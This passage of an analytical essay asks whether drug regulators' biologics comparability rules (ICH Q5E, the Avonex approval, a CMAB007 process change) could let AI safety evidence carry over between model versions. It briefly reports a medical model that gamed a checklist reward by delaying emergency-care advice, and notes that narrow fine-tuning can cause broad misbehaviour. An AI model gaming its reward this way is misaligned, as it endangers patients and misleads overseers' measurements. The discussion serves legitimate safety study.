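# Biologics comparability as a precedent for carrying safety evidence from one AI model version to the next

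## How clinical evidence survives a change in how a drug is made

Biologics comparability is the practice of showing that a medicine made by a changed manufacturing process is close enough to the original for the old clinical trials to still apply. Drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States share a guideline on it, ICH Q5E. Developers of AI models face a similar problem. When they replace a model, most of the safety evidence from real use is about the old one. Whether the regulators' solution could carry over to AI depends on how it works for drugs, so this section describes that first.

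### When the process was the product

A biologic is a medicine made by or from living cells, usually a large protein. The active ingredient of the multiple sclerosis drug Avonex, for example, is a protein called interferon beta-1a. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), it is a chain of 166 amino acids (the units that make up proteins) with a sugar chain at position 80 and a single bond between two sulphur atoms. Manufacturers insert altered DNA into cells, which then build the protein.

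A protein drug's formula does not fully determine what is in the vial. The amino acid chain has to fold into the right three-dimensional shape, the molecules in a batch vary somewhat, and the finished drug carries traces of the cells and chemicals used to make it. All of this depends on the manufacturing process, sometimes on details that look trivial. Proteins are often sensitive to the composition of a buffer or the conditions of a holding step. Laboratory tests can miss a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme that becomes apparent only much later, as the drug degrades in storage. Both examples are in FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the American edition of the guideline. A protein drug can also provoke an immune response against itself, a tendency known as immunogenicity, and a change in the molecule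 or its impurities may alter how often that happens.

Regulators used to treat the manufacturing process as part of a biologic's identity. FDA's *Demonstration of Comparability of Human Biological Products, Including Therapeutic Biotechnology-derived Products* (1996) explains that biologics had historically been mixtures so complex that in some cases nobody could identify the active component. FDA therefore relied on the manufacturer's methods, equipment and buildings to define the drug, and required a licence for the establishment as well as the drug. A change in any of these might have changed the drug, so FDA sometimes wanted new clinical studies to check.

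No manufacturer could run a full trial after every change to its process. Manufacturers make such changes often, both before and after approval, to produce on a larger scale, make the drug more stable, or comply with new regulations. Trials are slow; the Avonex trial, for example, ran from 1990 to 1994. If every change required a new trial, a manufacturer would have to forgo improvements or end up with trial results for a version of the drug it no longer made.

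FDA had not held to a strict rule. By 1996 it had accepted, case by case, moves from pilot to full-scale production, transfers of plants from one company to another, and changes in fermentation, purification and formulation. In 1990 it warned makers of cytokines (signalling proteins such as interferons) that if they significantly changed their process between the pivotal trials, the main ones supporting approval, and the licence application, they might need further studies, possibly clinical ones. In 1994 it told makers of monoclonal antibodies that extensive clinical data "may not be necessary", depending on the quality of their laboratory and animal data.

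The April 1996 guidance made this practice a stated policy. FDA justified it by pointing to better techniques for isolating and characterising large molecules, which let a manufacturer readily see what a process change did to its drug. If the drug had not changed in ways that matter, FDA saw no need to repeat the efficacy trials. The regulations required clinical data showing that "the manufactured product" met the standards for safety, purity and potency, but FDA read that phrase to cover data from a precursor product if the manufacturer could show that the two were comparable.

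FDA observed in the guidance that a minor change in a drug's characteristics can have a substantial effect on its pharmacology or none, and that the same is true of a major change. The size of a measured difference is therefore a poor guide to the size of its clinical effect. The agency was mainly concerned with whether there were grounds to expect the change to affect patients, which is harder to know than whether two measurements agree.

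### Avonex

A difficult case under the policy arose within weeks, and Judge Robertson (1996) set out its history in *Berlex Laboratories, Inc. v. Food and Drug Admin*. The biotechnology company Biogen owned half of a joint venture that made an interferon beta called BG9015 in Laupheim, Germany. The venture commissioned a doctor, Lawrence Jacobs, to run a clinical study of it in the United States, starting in 1990. In 1993, during the trial, the venture went into receivership and production stopped. The researchers had enough BG9015 in stock to finish the trial the following year, but by then nobody was making the drug.

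Biogen had been producing its own similar interferons in Cambridge, Massachusetts, since as early as 1991. It applied for approval of one of them, BG9216, based on the Jacobs trial. FDA concluded that BG9216 and BG9015 were not comparable and declined to consider the trial data. Biogen then developed another cell line and tried again. This time FDA had extensive biological, biochemical and biophysical analyses, along with pharmacokinetic studies in people, which track how the body absorbs and clears a drug. It judged the new product and BG9015 "biochemically and functionally equivalent" and approved the new product as Avonex on 17 May 1996. FDA had never before approved a biologic without full clinical trials on the actual product.

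The refusal of BG9216 is some of the best evidence that the comparison was more than a formality. The company, the agency and the trial were the same for both candidates, but only one passed. Robertson gives no reason for the refusal, so we cannot tell from this case which measurements led to it.

Berlex Laboratories made the rival drug Betaseron, for which it held seven years of market exclusivity under the Orphan Drug Act, which rewards the development of drugs for rare diseases. It sued on 26 April 1996, the day after FDA issued the guidance, because it correctly took the document as a sign that FDA would approve Avonex. Berlex argued that FDA had no good basis for finding Avonex clinically superior to Betaseron, which was the finding that allowed approval despite the exclusivity. It also argued that the law required full trials of Avonex itself, and that FDA should have sought public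 comment before issuing the guidance.

Robertson rejected all three claims on 7 October 1996. Betaseron caused skin tissue to die at the injection site in 5% of patients and Avonex in none, and he held that this difference was enough to call Avonex safer. He also held that neither the statute nor the regulations required a clinical study to have used the very product up for approval, and that FDA's reading of them was reasonable. He called the guidance "a policy development with identifiable antecedents" and held that it needed no public comment because it interpreted an existing rule rather than making a new one.

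Robertson ruled on FDA's authority to make the decision, finding ample support for it in the record but declining to substitute the court's judgment for the agency's on the science. Only use in patients could show whether Avonex would behave in them as BG9015 had, and some of that evidence came later. According to *Avonex label change*, a report in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet, FDA approved a revised label that put the rate of neutralising antibodies (antibodies that can block a drug's action) at 5%, or 13 of 261 patients. The earlier figure, from Phase III trials, was 24%, and the revision was based on changes in how Biogen made the drug. If the 24% comes from the Jacobs trial, as seems likely, then two versions that FDA had accepted as comparable differed almost fivefold on one measure of immunogenicity, a large gap to find after approval. The difference favoured patients,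 and the label described the clinical significance of the antibodies as unknown.

### ICH Q5E

An international guideline, Q5E, followed eight years later. Drug regulators agree on common technical guidelines through ICH, now called the International Council for Harmonisation, whose steering committee endorsed Q5E in November 2004. EMA's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005) came into operation in June 2005, the same month FDA published its version, and the two are nearly identical in wording. For FDA, the guideline is a recommendation, and it doesn't prescribe a particular set of tests.

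The products made before and after a manufacturing change are "comparable" when their quality attributes are highly similar and the change has had no adverse effect on safety or efficacy, including immunogenicity. Quality attributes are measurable properties that help indicate a drug's quality, such as its purity or potency. The products need not be identical, but where they differ, existing knowledge must be "sufficiently predictive" to ensure that the differences do no harm.

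A laboratory can establish that the new product contains slightly more of some molecular variant, but the same measurement cannot establish that patients will do as well on it. That conclusion also requires knowing how the variant relates to clinical results, and this knowledge has to come from earlier trials, long experience with the product, or related drugs.

ICH considers further animal or human studies unwarranted when laboratory studies alone give enough assurance. Otherwise, the manufacturer may need a bridging study, which is a nonclinical or clinical study that lets the manufacturer apply the existing data to the new product. This study might compare how the body handles the two versions or how often each provokes an immune response, but it does not have to prove again that the drug works.

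The manufacturer sets criteria in advance for what would count as highly similar, collects the data and compares. FDA lists five possible outcomes.

| What the comparison finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The products are highly similar, and the manufacturer foresees no adverse effect on safety or efficacy | Comparable; laboratory data can be enough |
| The products appear highly similar, but the tests are not sensitive enough to pick up differences that could matter | Undecided; the manufacturer should consider further laboratory tests, or animal or human studies |
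| The products appear highly similar with some differences, and experience and data justify treating these as harmless | Comparable |
| The products appear highly similar with some differences, and the manufacturer cannot exclude harm | Undecided; more laboratory data are unlikely to help, so the manufacturer should consider animal or human studies |
| The differences are too great for the products to count as highly similar | Not comparable; the guideline goes no further |

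Two manufacturers could measure the same difference in an attribute and still belong in different rows of this table. A manufacturer that knows from experience that the attribute doesn't affect patients can conclude that its product is comparable. One without that experience needs further animal or human studies, because measuring the attribute more precisely wouldn't show how the difference affects patients.

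If the comparison suggests that the new product is significantly safer or more effective, the two versions may not be comparable, because the improved drug differs from the one tested in the old trials. The regulator may accept the change anyway.

How thorough the comparison needs to be depends on how much evidence from the old product must carry over to the new one. There is little need for a comparison if the change comes before any animal studies, since the manufacturer will run those studies on the new product anyway. For changes during early clinical testing, the comparison is usually lighter. If the change comes late in development and the manufacturer plans no more trials, ICH expects a comparison as comprehensive as for a drug already approved.

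The 2004 guideline, Q5E, still stands, but ICH is writing an annex to it for advanced therapies, such as gene therapies and treatments that consist of living cells. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, a notice from Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, about the ICH assembly of May 2025, lists the annex among the planned guidelines. *ICH looks to revamp its guidelines on cell and gene therapies* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes an ICH discussion group's reason for the annex, which is that Q5E suits "well characterized biological products" but its principles are "difficult to strictly apply" to more complex and variable products. The group wanted a broader, risk-based approach that weighs the totality of the evidence. EMA considers gene therapies delivered by a vector close enough to ordinary biotechnology products for Q5E to apply more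 extensively to them than to other advanced therapies. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that, in June 2026, ICH working groups had made "good progress" on guidelines including the annex.

ICH is also adapting Q5E's concepts to biosimilars, which are close copies of a biologic made by other manufacturers. *Utility of Comparative Efficacy Studies in Biosimilar Development* describes a planned guideline that is meant to establish when these manufacturers can skip a trial comparing the copy's efficacy with the original's.

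### The inference in four premises

ICH does not lay out its reasoning as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it.

1. The change is of a qualifying kind. Q5E assumes, for instance, a single manufacturer who can test the old and new products directly against each other.
2. The manufacturer measured the right attributes, with methods able to detect the differences that matter.
3. The old and new products are similar enough in those attributes.
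4. Similarity in those attributes predicts similar clinical results.

If all four hold, the clinical evidence from the old product applies to the new one.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. BG9216 presumably failed on similarity. A product with a harmful impurity that none of the tests cover would pass on similarity but fail on measurement, and the data would not reveal the problem. The link from attributes to clinical results is the hardest to check, because checking it directly would require the trial that the exercise is meant to avoid. Support for it has to come from past changes after which someone followed the patients. A successful exercise also does not improve the old evidence, so if the original trial was too small to reveal a rare side effect, that risk remains unknown for the new product.

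For an AI model, the evidence at stake comes from deployment: incident reports, monitoring data, and time in service without serious harm. This evidence takes time to gather. For a widely used model, the main reason is probably the delay in noticing harm rather than a shortage of conversations. About three million independent conversations without a given harm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in no more than one in a million, and a popular model may have that many in a day. But a conversation counts as harmless only if someone would have noticed the harm. A user has to connect the damage with the model and report it. Bad medical advice may take months to cause harm, and a security flaw in generated code has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

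By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the new version will have no safety record. The developer is roughly where Biogen was in 1994, with evidence about a product that is no longer in production. It could set the old record aside and start a new one, but it would probably replace the model again before that record matured. Or it could try to show that the two versions are comparable. There appears to be no published proposal to apply Q5E itself to general-purpose AI models, so the second option rests on an analogy for now, and each of the four premises would need a testable AI counterpart.

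## Which changes qualify and which make a new product

The first of the four premises is that the change is of a kind the method can handle. Q5E, as FDA published it, sets three conditions, and a change has to meet all of them:

- The product is a protein or polypeptide, or is made from one. It comes from cultured cells, and the manufacturer can highly purify and characterise it.
- A single manufacturer makes the change and can directly compare test results from the old and new product. It may use a contract manufacturer.
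- The product is in development or already authorised.

The third condition excludes very little, but the other two matter. A manufacturer that cannot purify and characterise its product learns little from matching test results about what is in the vial. A company that does not control the process may not know what changed, or may have none of the old product left to test. ICH says the same principles might apply to other products, such as proteins isolated from tissue, and advises manufacturers to ask their regulator.

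An AI developer replacing its own model would meet the second condition more easily than a drug maker does. Batches of a drug expire, but a developer can store the old model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) and run both versions on the same inputs years later. The first condition is harder to meet. The developer knows every weight exactly, but nobody can yet predict from the weights how a model will behave across all the inputs it will receive, so characterising a model mostly means testing its behaviour.

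Q5E's footnote on improvement, under which a significantly better product may be acceptable even if it is not comparable, would also matter more for AI. A drug maker that moves to a larger tank usually wants the drug to stay the same, so it should rarely need the footnote. AI developers usually release a new model because it is better than the last.

Even a safer model may not qualify to inherit the safety record of a worse one, because a more capable model also gets different work. If the new version is much better at programming, users will give it longer tasks and more access to their systems, and a low incident rate on short tasks is weak evidence about how safe it will be in that work. The footnote separates the decision to accept a new product from the decision about whether it is similar enough to inherit the old evidence, so a developer's new model could be accepted without inheriting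 that evidence.

### How regulators sort changes by risk

A change that meets Q5E's conditions may still require anything from an entry in an annual report to a full review before sale. In the United States, *Changes to an approved application* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations, defines the categories. They depend on whether the change has a substantial, moderate or minimal potential to harm the product's quality in ways that bear on safety or effectiveness. The EU sorts such changes, which it calls "variations", in a similar way under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025), which have applied since January 2026.

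| When the regulator gets involved | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the change first | Prior-approval supplement, e.g. for a new cell line | Type II variation, e.g. for a new site making a biological active substance |
| Gets notice first and can object | 30-day supplement, e.g. for replacing equipment with a similar but not identical kind | Type IB variation, e.g. for a new laboratory running a biological test on batches of the active substance |
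| Hears about it afterwards | Annual report, e.g. for adding a test method at least as good as the approved one | Type IA variation, e.g. for a new site storing the cell bank under identical conditions |

The category determines how closely the regulator reviews a change, and when. Under the US rule, a manufacturer must assess the effects of every change before it distributes the changed product, even changes that it will only mention in the annual report.

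The EU treats some changes outside the table as "extensions" and evaluates them by the same procedure as an original authorisation. Replacing a biological active substance with one of slightly different molecular structure is an extension, even where safety and efficacy are not significantly different. A manufacturer can therefore show that a new molecule performs as well as the old one and still not have the replacement treated as a process change.

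*Quality changes to approved biotherapeutic product* (Hamel and Kang, 2019) reports on a World Health Organization workshop at which regulators and manufacturers sorted fictitious changes into categories. They classed a switch between two closely related hamster cell lines as a major change. A switch from hamster cells to mouse cells would probably need a new marketing application, even though the cells would make the same protein. The mouse cells would probably attach different sugars to the protein, which could alter how the drug works in the body, and would leave different traces of their own proteins in the drug, which could change how strongly the immune system reacts to it.

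The participants disagreed about another case, in which a manufacturer switched to a cell culture medium free of animal components. Three groups called the change moderate and one called it major. Hamel and Kang consider both answers valid because the case description didn't specify which ingredient the manufacturer had replaced. Removing bovine serum could affect the protein substantially, while replacing a minor ingredient might affect it much less. The description "new medium" was too coarse to determine the category, and "fine-tuned model" would probably be too coarse as well.

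Regulators can also reclassify a type of change as experience with it grows. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1701* (2024) ended the EU's practice of treating certain quality changes to biologics as major by default, citing decades of experience in making them. AI developers have far less experience with most kinds of change to a large model.

### Agreeing on the tests in advance

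A manufacturer that plans a change can settle the tests with the regulator beforehand through a comparability protocol, which FDA explains in *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022). In the protocol, the manufacturer describes the planned change, the risks it foresees, the tests it will run and the results that will count as success. If it expects the change to alter a quality attribute, it must also predict and justify the difference. FDA reviews the protocol either with the original application or as a prior-approval supplement.

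The manufacturer then makes the change and runs the tests, normally comparing the old and new product side by side. If the results meet every criterion, the manufacturer can usually report the change in a lower category than otherwise required. If the results miss any criterion, the manufacturer must not distribute the new product under the protocol, but it can revise the plan with FDA or apply through the ordinary route.

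Fixing the criteria first removes the temptation to dismiss a difference as harmless. That temptation is strong for a manufacturer that has already paid for a new process, or a developer that has already trained a new model.

FDA advises against using these protocols for changes described too vaguely to test, such as "to modify the manufacturing process". It also advises against them when the product is so difficult to characterise that no tests defined in advance could determine a change's effect, or when assessing the change would need animal or human data. A manufacturer can still use a protocol in these cases to agree with FDA on what data it will collect, but would generally not get the lighter reporting.

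The closest US rule for AI covers medical devices. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a manufacturer submit, along with its device, a predetermined change control plan describing later changes that would ordinarily need a new submission. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. FDA's final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A company whose software reads medical scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner, and commit to releasing the result only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a held-back test set.

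A drug maker uses a comparability protocol to show that a change has not harmed a product it mostly wants to keep the same, while a device maker often uses a change control plan to improve the product. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the marketed device has a change control plan, Congress allows comparison only with the version that FDA cleared or approved, not with a version since modified under the plan.

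The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Once the duties for these systems apply, the provider must confirm through an assessment that a system conforms to the Act before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

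For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree that the planned changes are acceptable. This makes the EU rule a considerably weaker check on the developer than FDA's. Both rules require the new version to stay within the plan and keep meeting the requirements, but neither requires it to behave like the old one.

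Both also depend on an intended purpose narrow enough to test against. A developer of a general-purpose model could write a good plan for moving it to new chips, but FDA's objection to vague protocols would apply to a plan "to improve reasoning", because nobody could list in advance what else might change.

### A ladder of changes to an AI model

No regulator appears to have sorted changes to general-purpose models in this way. The list below does so by analogy with the drug categories, starting with the changes that keep most of the old model.

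| Change to the model | What carries over | Closest drug change |
|---|---|---|
| Serving hardware or numerical precision | The weights, apart from rounding | Similar but not identical equipment (moderate in the US) |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message | The weights | New formulation (usually major in the US) |
| Narrow fine-tuning, or brief further training on one kind of task | Most of the weights' values, nearly unchanged | Closely related cell line (major), or a slightly altered molecule (an EU extension) |
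| New post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant | The pretrained model underneath | Altered molecule (an EU extension) |
| New pretraining, in which the model learns from scratch on a large body of text | Perhaps data and methods, but no weights | Unrelated cell line or new molecule (a new application) |

The distinction between a process change and a new molecule matters because no comparison can test everything. A manufacturer that changes its equipment but keeps the same cells and amino acid sequence has reason to expect that untested properties will match too, whereas with a new molecule, the test results are the only reason to expect a match. Shared weights could similarly give some grounds for expecting two versions of an AI model to behave alike on untested inputs.

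Those grounds are strongest on the lowest rung, where a developer changes the chips or stores the weights at lower precision. These are the clearest counterpart of a process change because the developer intends to serve the same model. Different chips may round numbers in a different order as they calculate, and the tiny discrepancies occasionally change the next word and, with it, the rest of the answer. A developer can check for this directly by giving both set-ups the same text and comparing the probability each assigns to every possible next word. Lower precision changes those probabilities more and would need a fuller comparison.

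A model's output can get worse even when its weights stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. At its worst, one bug misrouted 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into the output. The bugs were in the system that served the model, so comparing weights would not have revealed them.

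The evidence is against treating a new system prompt as a minor change, even though it is easy to write and reverse. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write notes of medical appointments. The auditors used another model as a judge to decide which suspected errors in the notes were real. When they changed only the judge's instructions, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The paper also cites a study of a prompt meant to curb unsafe overconfidence. The prompt cut overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as rated by an AI judge, but it also cut correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. Changing a prompt therefore looks like changing a drug's formulation, which leaves the active substance the same but usually counts as a major change under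 the US rule.

Narrow fine-tuning is the hardest change to classify. The developer means to change the model's conduct on one subject only, so a comparison can check whether its conduct on other subjects has stayed the same. That favours treating fine-tuning as a major process change. The case for calling the result a new product is that the developer has altered the weights on purpose, as a chemist might alter a molecule, and that researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. It is probably best to treat narrow fine-tuning provisionally as a process change, and as a new product if the model's conduct shifts outside the intended subject.

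New post-training makes a new product, as a new molecule would, even though the pretrained model is the same. Post-training shapes when the model refuses, how it handles a user in distress and how freely it acts on its own, and a safety record is mostly about these behaviors. It can also cause problems that its own measurements miss. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a medical model was trained with a reward that totaled points from a checklist. The model could delay the most important instruction, such as telling the patient to call emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. On physician-written criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training.

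A model from a new pretraining run shares no weights with its predecessor, and the two may have only a name and a developer in common. Similar test scores would then be the only evidence that they behave similarly.

Developers might object that this sets the bar too high, because a company that replaces its pretrained model every year would never build up a record. Drug regulators make one exception of this sort, but it offers AI developers little support. The EU lets makers of flu vaccines change the active substance annually through a fast-track procedure, and under the 2024 regulation the European Commission opened it to coronavirus vaccines too. EMA has to give its opinion within 55 days. Flu vaccine makers change the strain and keep most of the rest, and they have done this every year for decades, whereas a new pretraining run changes nearly everything about the model at once.

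### Small edits with wide effects

Some would reject the ladder altogether because it sorts changes by size. If one sentence in a prompt or a few hours of fine-tuning can change much of a model's behavior, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, and relying on it gives false comfort.

Drug regulators have the same problem. FDA acknowledged in 1996 that a minor change in a drug can have a substantial effect. Regulators therefore sort changes by their potential for harm, which is why a new ingredient can need prior approval while a new storage site does not. They also make the manufacturer test the product whatever the category. Hamel and Kang add a rule from the WHO guidelines that a change counts as minor only if it meets listed conditions. If it fails one, it moves up to the next category. A change in how an AI model is served could count as minor if next-word probabilities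 vary no more than they would from ordinary rounding, and as moderate or major otherwise.

So the ladder is still usable despite the objection if it only sets a starting point. A change on a low rung would still be tested, and a bad result could move it up. Moving a whole class of changes down should take a long history of such changes turning out well, as it did for biologics in the EU.

The objection weakens the argument from shared weights more. A protein's sequence fairly tightly constrains what the molecule can do. But if training on one subject can change a model's behavior on others, two models with nearly the same weights may behave differently on subjects nobody tested. Shared weights are then weaker grounds than a shared sequence for trusting what hasn't been tested. How much weaker depends on how far the effects of narrow updates usually spread, which researchers can measure.

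AI changes are easier to undo than drug changes. A developer can often restore an old prompt in minutes, while a drug maker has to recall vials from pharmacies. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend scaling the evidence to the plausible harm, the number of patients a change reaches and how quickly the clinic can undo it. Quick reversal is a good reason to ask for less evidence before a small change, provided someone is watching closely enough to notice a problem. It helps much less with harms that take months to appear.

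### When someone else controls the model

Everything so far assumes that the developer does the comparing. But many businesses build products on another company's model, which they reach through a programming interface. Chishti and colleagues point out that the provider can change the weights, safety policies or serving system while the interface stays the same. They cite research by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop seems to have come from formatting marks that the later version put around its code. The marks may be harmless to a person reading the answer, but they would break a program that tried to run it.

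Chishti and colleagues also ran a small trial in which they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each, and checked the answers against set requirements. The models handled authentication and database code consistently, but differed more when asked for data in a strict format. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. They suspect the provider made an unannounced change. But they also saw the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another with no change, so chance could explain the later failure equally well.

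The business's basic problem is that it cannot tell whether a difference came from the weights, a safety filter, the serving system or ordinary randomness. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the business also cannot run the two side by side. It controls neither the process nor the old product, so it fails Q5E's second condition on both counts.

Chishti and colleagues propose that businesses write down what they need from the model, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that misses a threshold. In their example, at least 95% of generated database code has to pass its tests, all structured output has to be valid, and no code may contain a security violation. This is sensible, but it shows only whether the new version meets the business's requirements, whereas a comparability exercise tests whether it behaves like the old one. If the provider has already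 replaced the model in place, the business may also be unable to block the update. It can then only switch to a fallback or stop using the model.

According to FDA, a drug maker with none of the old material left may be able to compare the new product with established reference standards, if it justifies doing so. A business could likewise save a large set of the old version's answers and compare the new version's answers with them. But once the old version was gone, the business could not ask it new questions, so it could not compare the two versions on any risk it hadn't thought of beforehand.

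Chishti and colleagues write that providers rarely expose version identifiers. That is true of the chat website they used, but large providers often offer dated versions through their programming interfaces and keep the old version running for a while after releasing the new one. A business can compare the two directly during this overlap. It still depends on the provider to disclose changes to the serving system, which can alter a model's behaviour while the version name stays the same. Q5E lets a drug company count a contract manufacturer's work as its own. A contract with an AI provider could do something similar by requiring the provider to give notice of each change, describe it and keep both versions available long enough to test.

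The model used for grading may also change. Businesses increasingly use one model to judge another's output, and Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that when a vendor updates the judge's underlying model, the result is a new judge, even if the product name stays the same. A business that graded the old version of a model in March and the new version in June could then find a difference that came entirely from the judge. To rule that out, it would have to grade both sets of answers again with the same judge.

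## A comparability exercise step by step

Once a change qualifies, the manufacturer still has to show that the new product is comparable. A well-documented example is CMAB007, a Chinese biosimilar of the allergy drug omalizumab, which Novartis sells as Xolair. Omalizumab is an antibody that treats asthma and hives by binding immunoglobulin E (IgE), the molecule that sets off allergic reactions, before it can attach to immune cells. China approved CMAB007 in May 2023. The manufacturer, Taizhou Mabtech, later changed the medium its cells grow in, let them grow for 12–16 days instead of 10–14, and replaced one purification step. The yield rose fivefold. The cell line and tank size stayed the same, so this was a change to the process rather than the molecule.

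In *A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare the old and new versions with each other and with Xolair. They acknowledge that the manufacturer ran the study, which could have biased it, and point to outside analysis and regulatory oversight as safeguards. But a company that wants a larger yield has an interest in every choice of attribute, range and batch.

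### Ranking the attributes

A protein has too many measurable attributes to test them all with equal rigour, so the manufacturer ranks them first. Wang and colleagues scored each attribute on how much it could affect patients and on how uncertain that effect was. FDA's *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars* (2025) recommends the same two factors. It recommends ranking an attribute higher when its effect is unknown, even if it seems harmless. An attribute that is high-risk in one respect, such as immunogenicity, counts as high-risk overall, even if it scores well in other respects.

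| Tier | Main attributes | Requirement for the new batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Binding to IgE; ability to keep IgE off its receptor | Within 1.5 standard deviations of the comparison product's mean |
| 2 (medium risk) | Attached sugars; strength of binding to IgE and two cell receptors; variants in size, charge and water repellence | Within 3 standard deviations of the mean, or within fixed limits for impurities |
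| 3 (low risk, or hard to put a range on) | Amino acid sequence; folding; behaviour under stress | Match the theoretical value, or show a similar profile |

The amino acid sequence is in tier 3 even though a wrong amino acid could ruin the drug. The sequence either matches or it doesn't, so a range would make no sense.

### Batches and acceptance ranges

Wang and colleagues compared 9 new batches with 28 old ones and 14 batches of Xolair. They included Xolair, the original drug, to guard against drift away from it. For each tier 1 attribute, they set an acceptable range of 1.5 standard deviations either side of the old batches' mean, then set a second range the same way from the Xolair batches.

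For biological activity, this gave a range of 91–113% from the old batches and 91–121% from Xolair. The first range implies that the old batches averaged about 102%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The new batches stayed within both ranges, and within the corresponding ranges for IgE binding.

Requiring all nine new batches to fall within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean is a demanding standard. If batches follow a bell curve, about 87% of those from an unchanged process fall within that range, so all nine would do so only about 27% of the time. Passing is therefore mild evidence that the new batches vary less than the old ones did.

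With three batches, an unchanged process would pass 65% of the time. EMA's *Reflection paper on statistical methodology for the comparative assessment of quality attributes* (2021) objects that ranges let a manufacturer improve its chances of passing by collecting less evidence. EMA also rejects the common assumption that three batches are enough without further justification. For new biosimilars, FDA recommends at least 10 batches of the original and 6 to 10 of the copy, so the CMAB007 comparison was a reasonable size by that standard.

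The range is wider when the old batches vary more. If their standard deviation had been twice as large, the range for activity would have been about 80–124%, and a worse new product could have passed. A manufacturer with an erratic process therefore gets an easier target. So would an AI developer with an erratic old model, if it set its limits by how much that model's behaviour varied.

Some of the variation may come from the test rather than the drug. In its 2017 draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity*, later withdrawn, FDA warned manufacturers not to use a noisy test to justify a wide range, and advised them to improve the test or repeat the measurement instead. The limits themselves also become highly variable when there are few reference batches and only one sample from each, as Oliva and Llabrés (2021) point out in *New Quality-Range-Setting Method*.

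Pooling batches from different regions can also widen a range. Wang and colleagues combined Xolair batches from China, the United States and Europe, but FDA does not accept biosimilar criteria that combine US and foreign batches. The pooling probably did little harm in tier 1, because the new batches also had to fit the narrower range from the old product.

The width of an attribute's range can depend more on how much the old batches varied than on its tier. Wang and colleagues put the strength of binding to IgE in tier 2, which uses a looser multiplier of 3. But the old batches varied so little on this measure that the range was only 97–104%, narrower than for either attribute in tier 1.

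Every batch of a drug must pass release tests before sale, but in Q5E FDA considers these tests generally inadequate on their own for judging a process change, because manufacturers choose them to confirm routine quality rather than to characterise the product fully. A result, such as an impurity level, can meet the release limit and still depart from the product's history, which may mean that something has changed.

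For impurities, Wang and colleagues nevertheless used fixed specification limits. They allowed clumps of molecules to make up at most 5.0% of the product. But on the same test, they required at least 97.8% of it to be single, intact molecules, which left at most 2.2% for everything else, including clumps. The 5.0% limit was therefore redundant.

### Structure and activity

Every test misses some kinds of difference, so FDA suggests measuring the same attribute by more than one method where necessary, each based on a different physical or biological principle. Wang and colleagues did this for most of the important attributes. They separated the molecules by size in solution, and again under conditions that unfold proteins. They checked folding in four ways, including measuring how the protein responded to heat and how it absorbed polarised light. They measured binding to IgE with both a plate-based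 test and a sensor.

A manufacturer also has to ask whether the change could create something the old tests would miss. Q5E gives the example of proteins left over from the host cells. If the new process leaves a different mixture of them, a test designed for the old mixture may no longer measure them properly, and the manufacturer may have to modify it. A new raw material or purification step may require a new test.

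Both concerns apply to CMAB007. The old purification step separated molecules by how strongly they repel water, and the new one separates them by charge, so water-repelling variants that the old step removed might now remain. Wang and colleagues measured these variants and found levels consistent with those in the old product. They also report that the new process cleared impurities about as well as the old one, though their tier table does not list host-cell proteins.

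The amino acid sequence and the bonds between its sulphur atoms were identical in all three products, and the folding tests gave consistent results. One sugar variant was slightly more common in the new product than in Xolair, though still within the old product's range. Wang and colleagues dismissed the difference because omalizumab does not depend on the part of the antibody that carries this sugar. That is plausible, but they also call the attribute non-critical while listing it in tier 2 of their table of critical attributes. EMA warns that a manufacturer that explains away an unexpectedly large difference afterwards may be contradicting its own ranking. This difference was small, so the inconsistency probably did not affect the result.

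Another result is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues separated the drug into fractions by electrical charge and tested the biological activity of each.

| Fraction | New product | Old product | Xolair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidic | 93–102% | 120% | 117% |
| Main | 93–109% | 126% | 117% |
| Basic | 89–97% | 121% | 115% |

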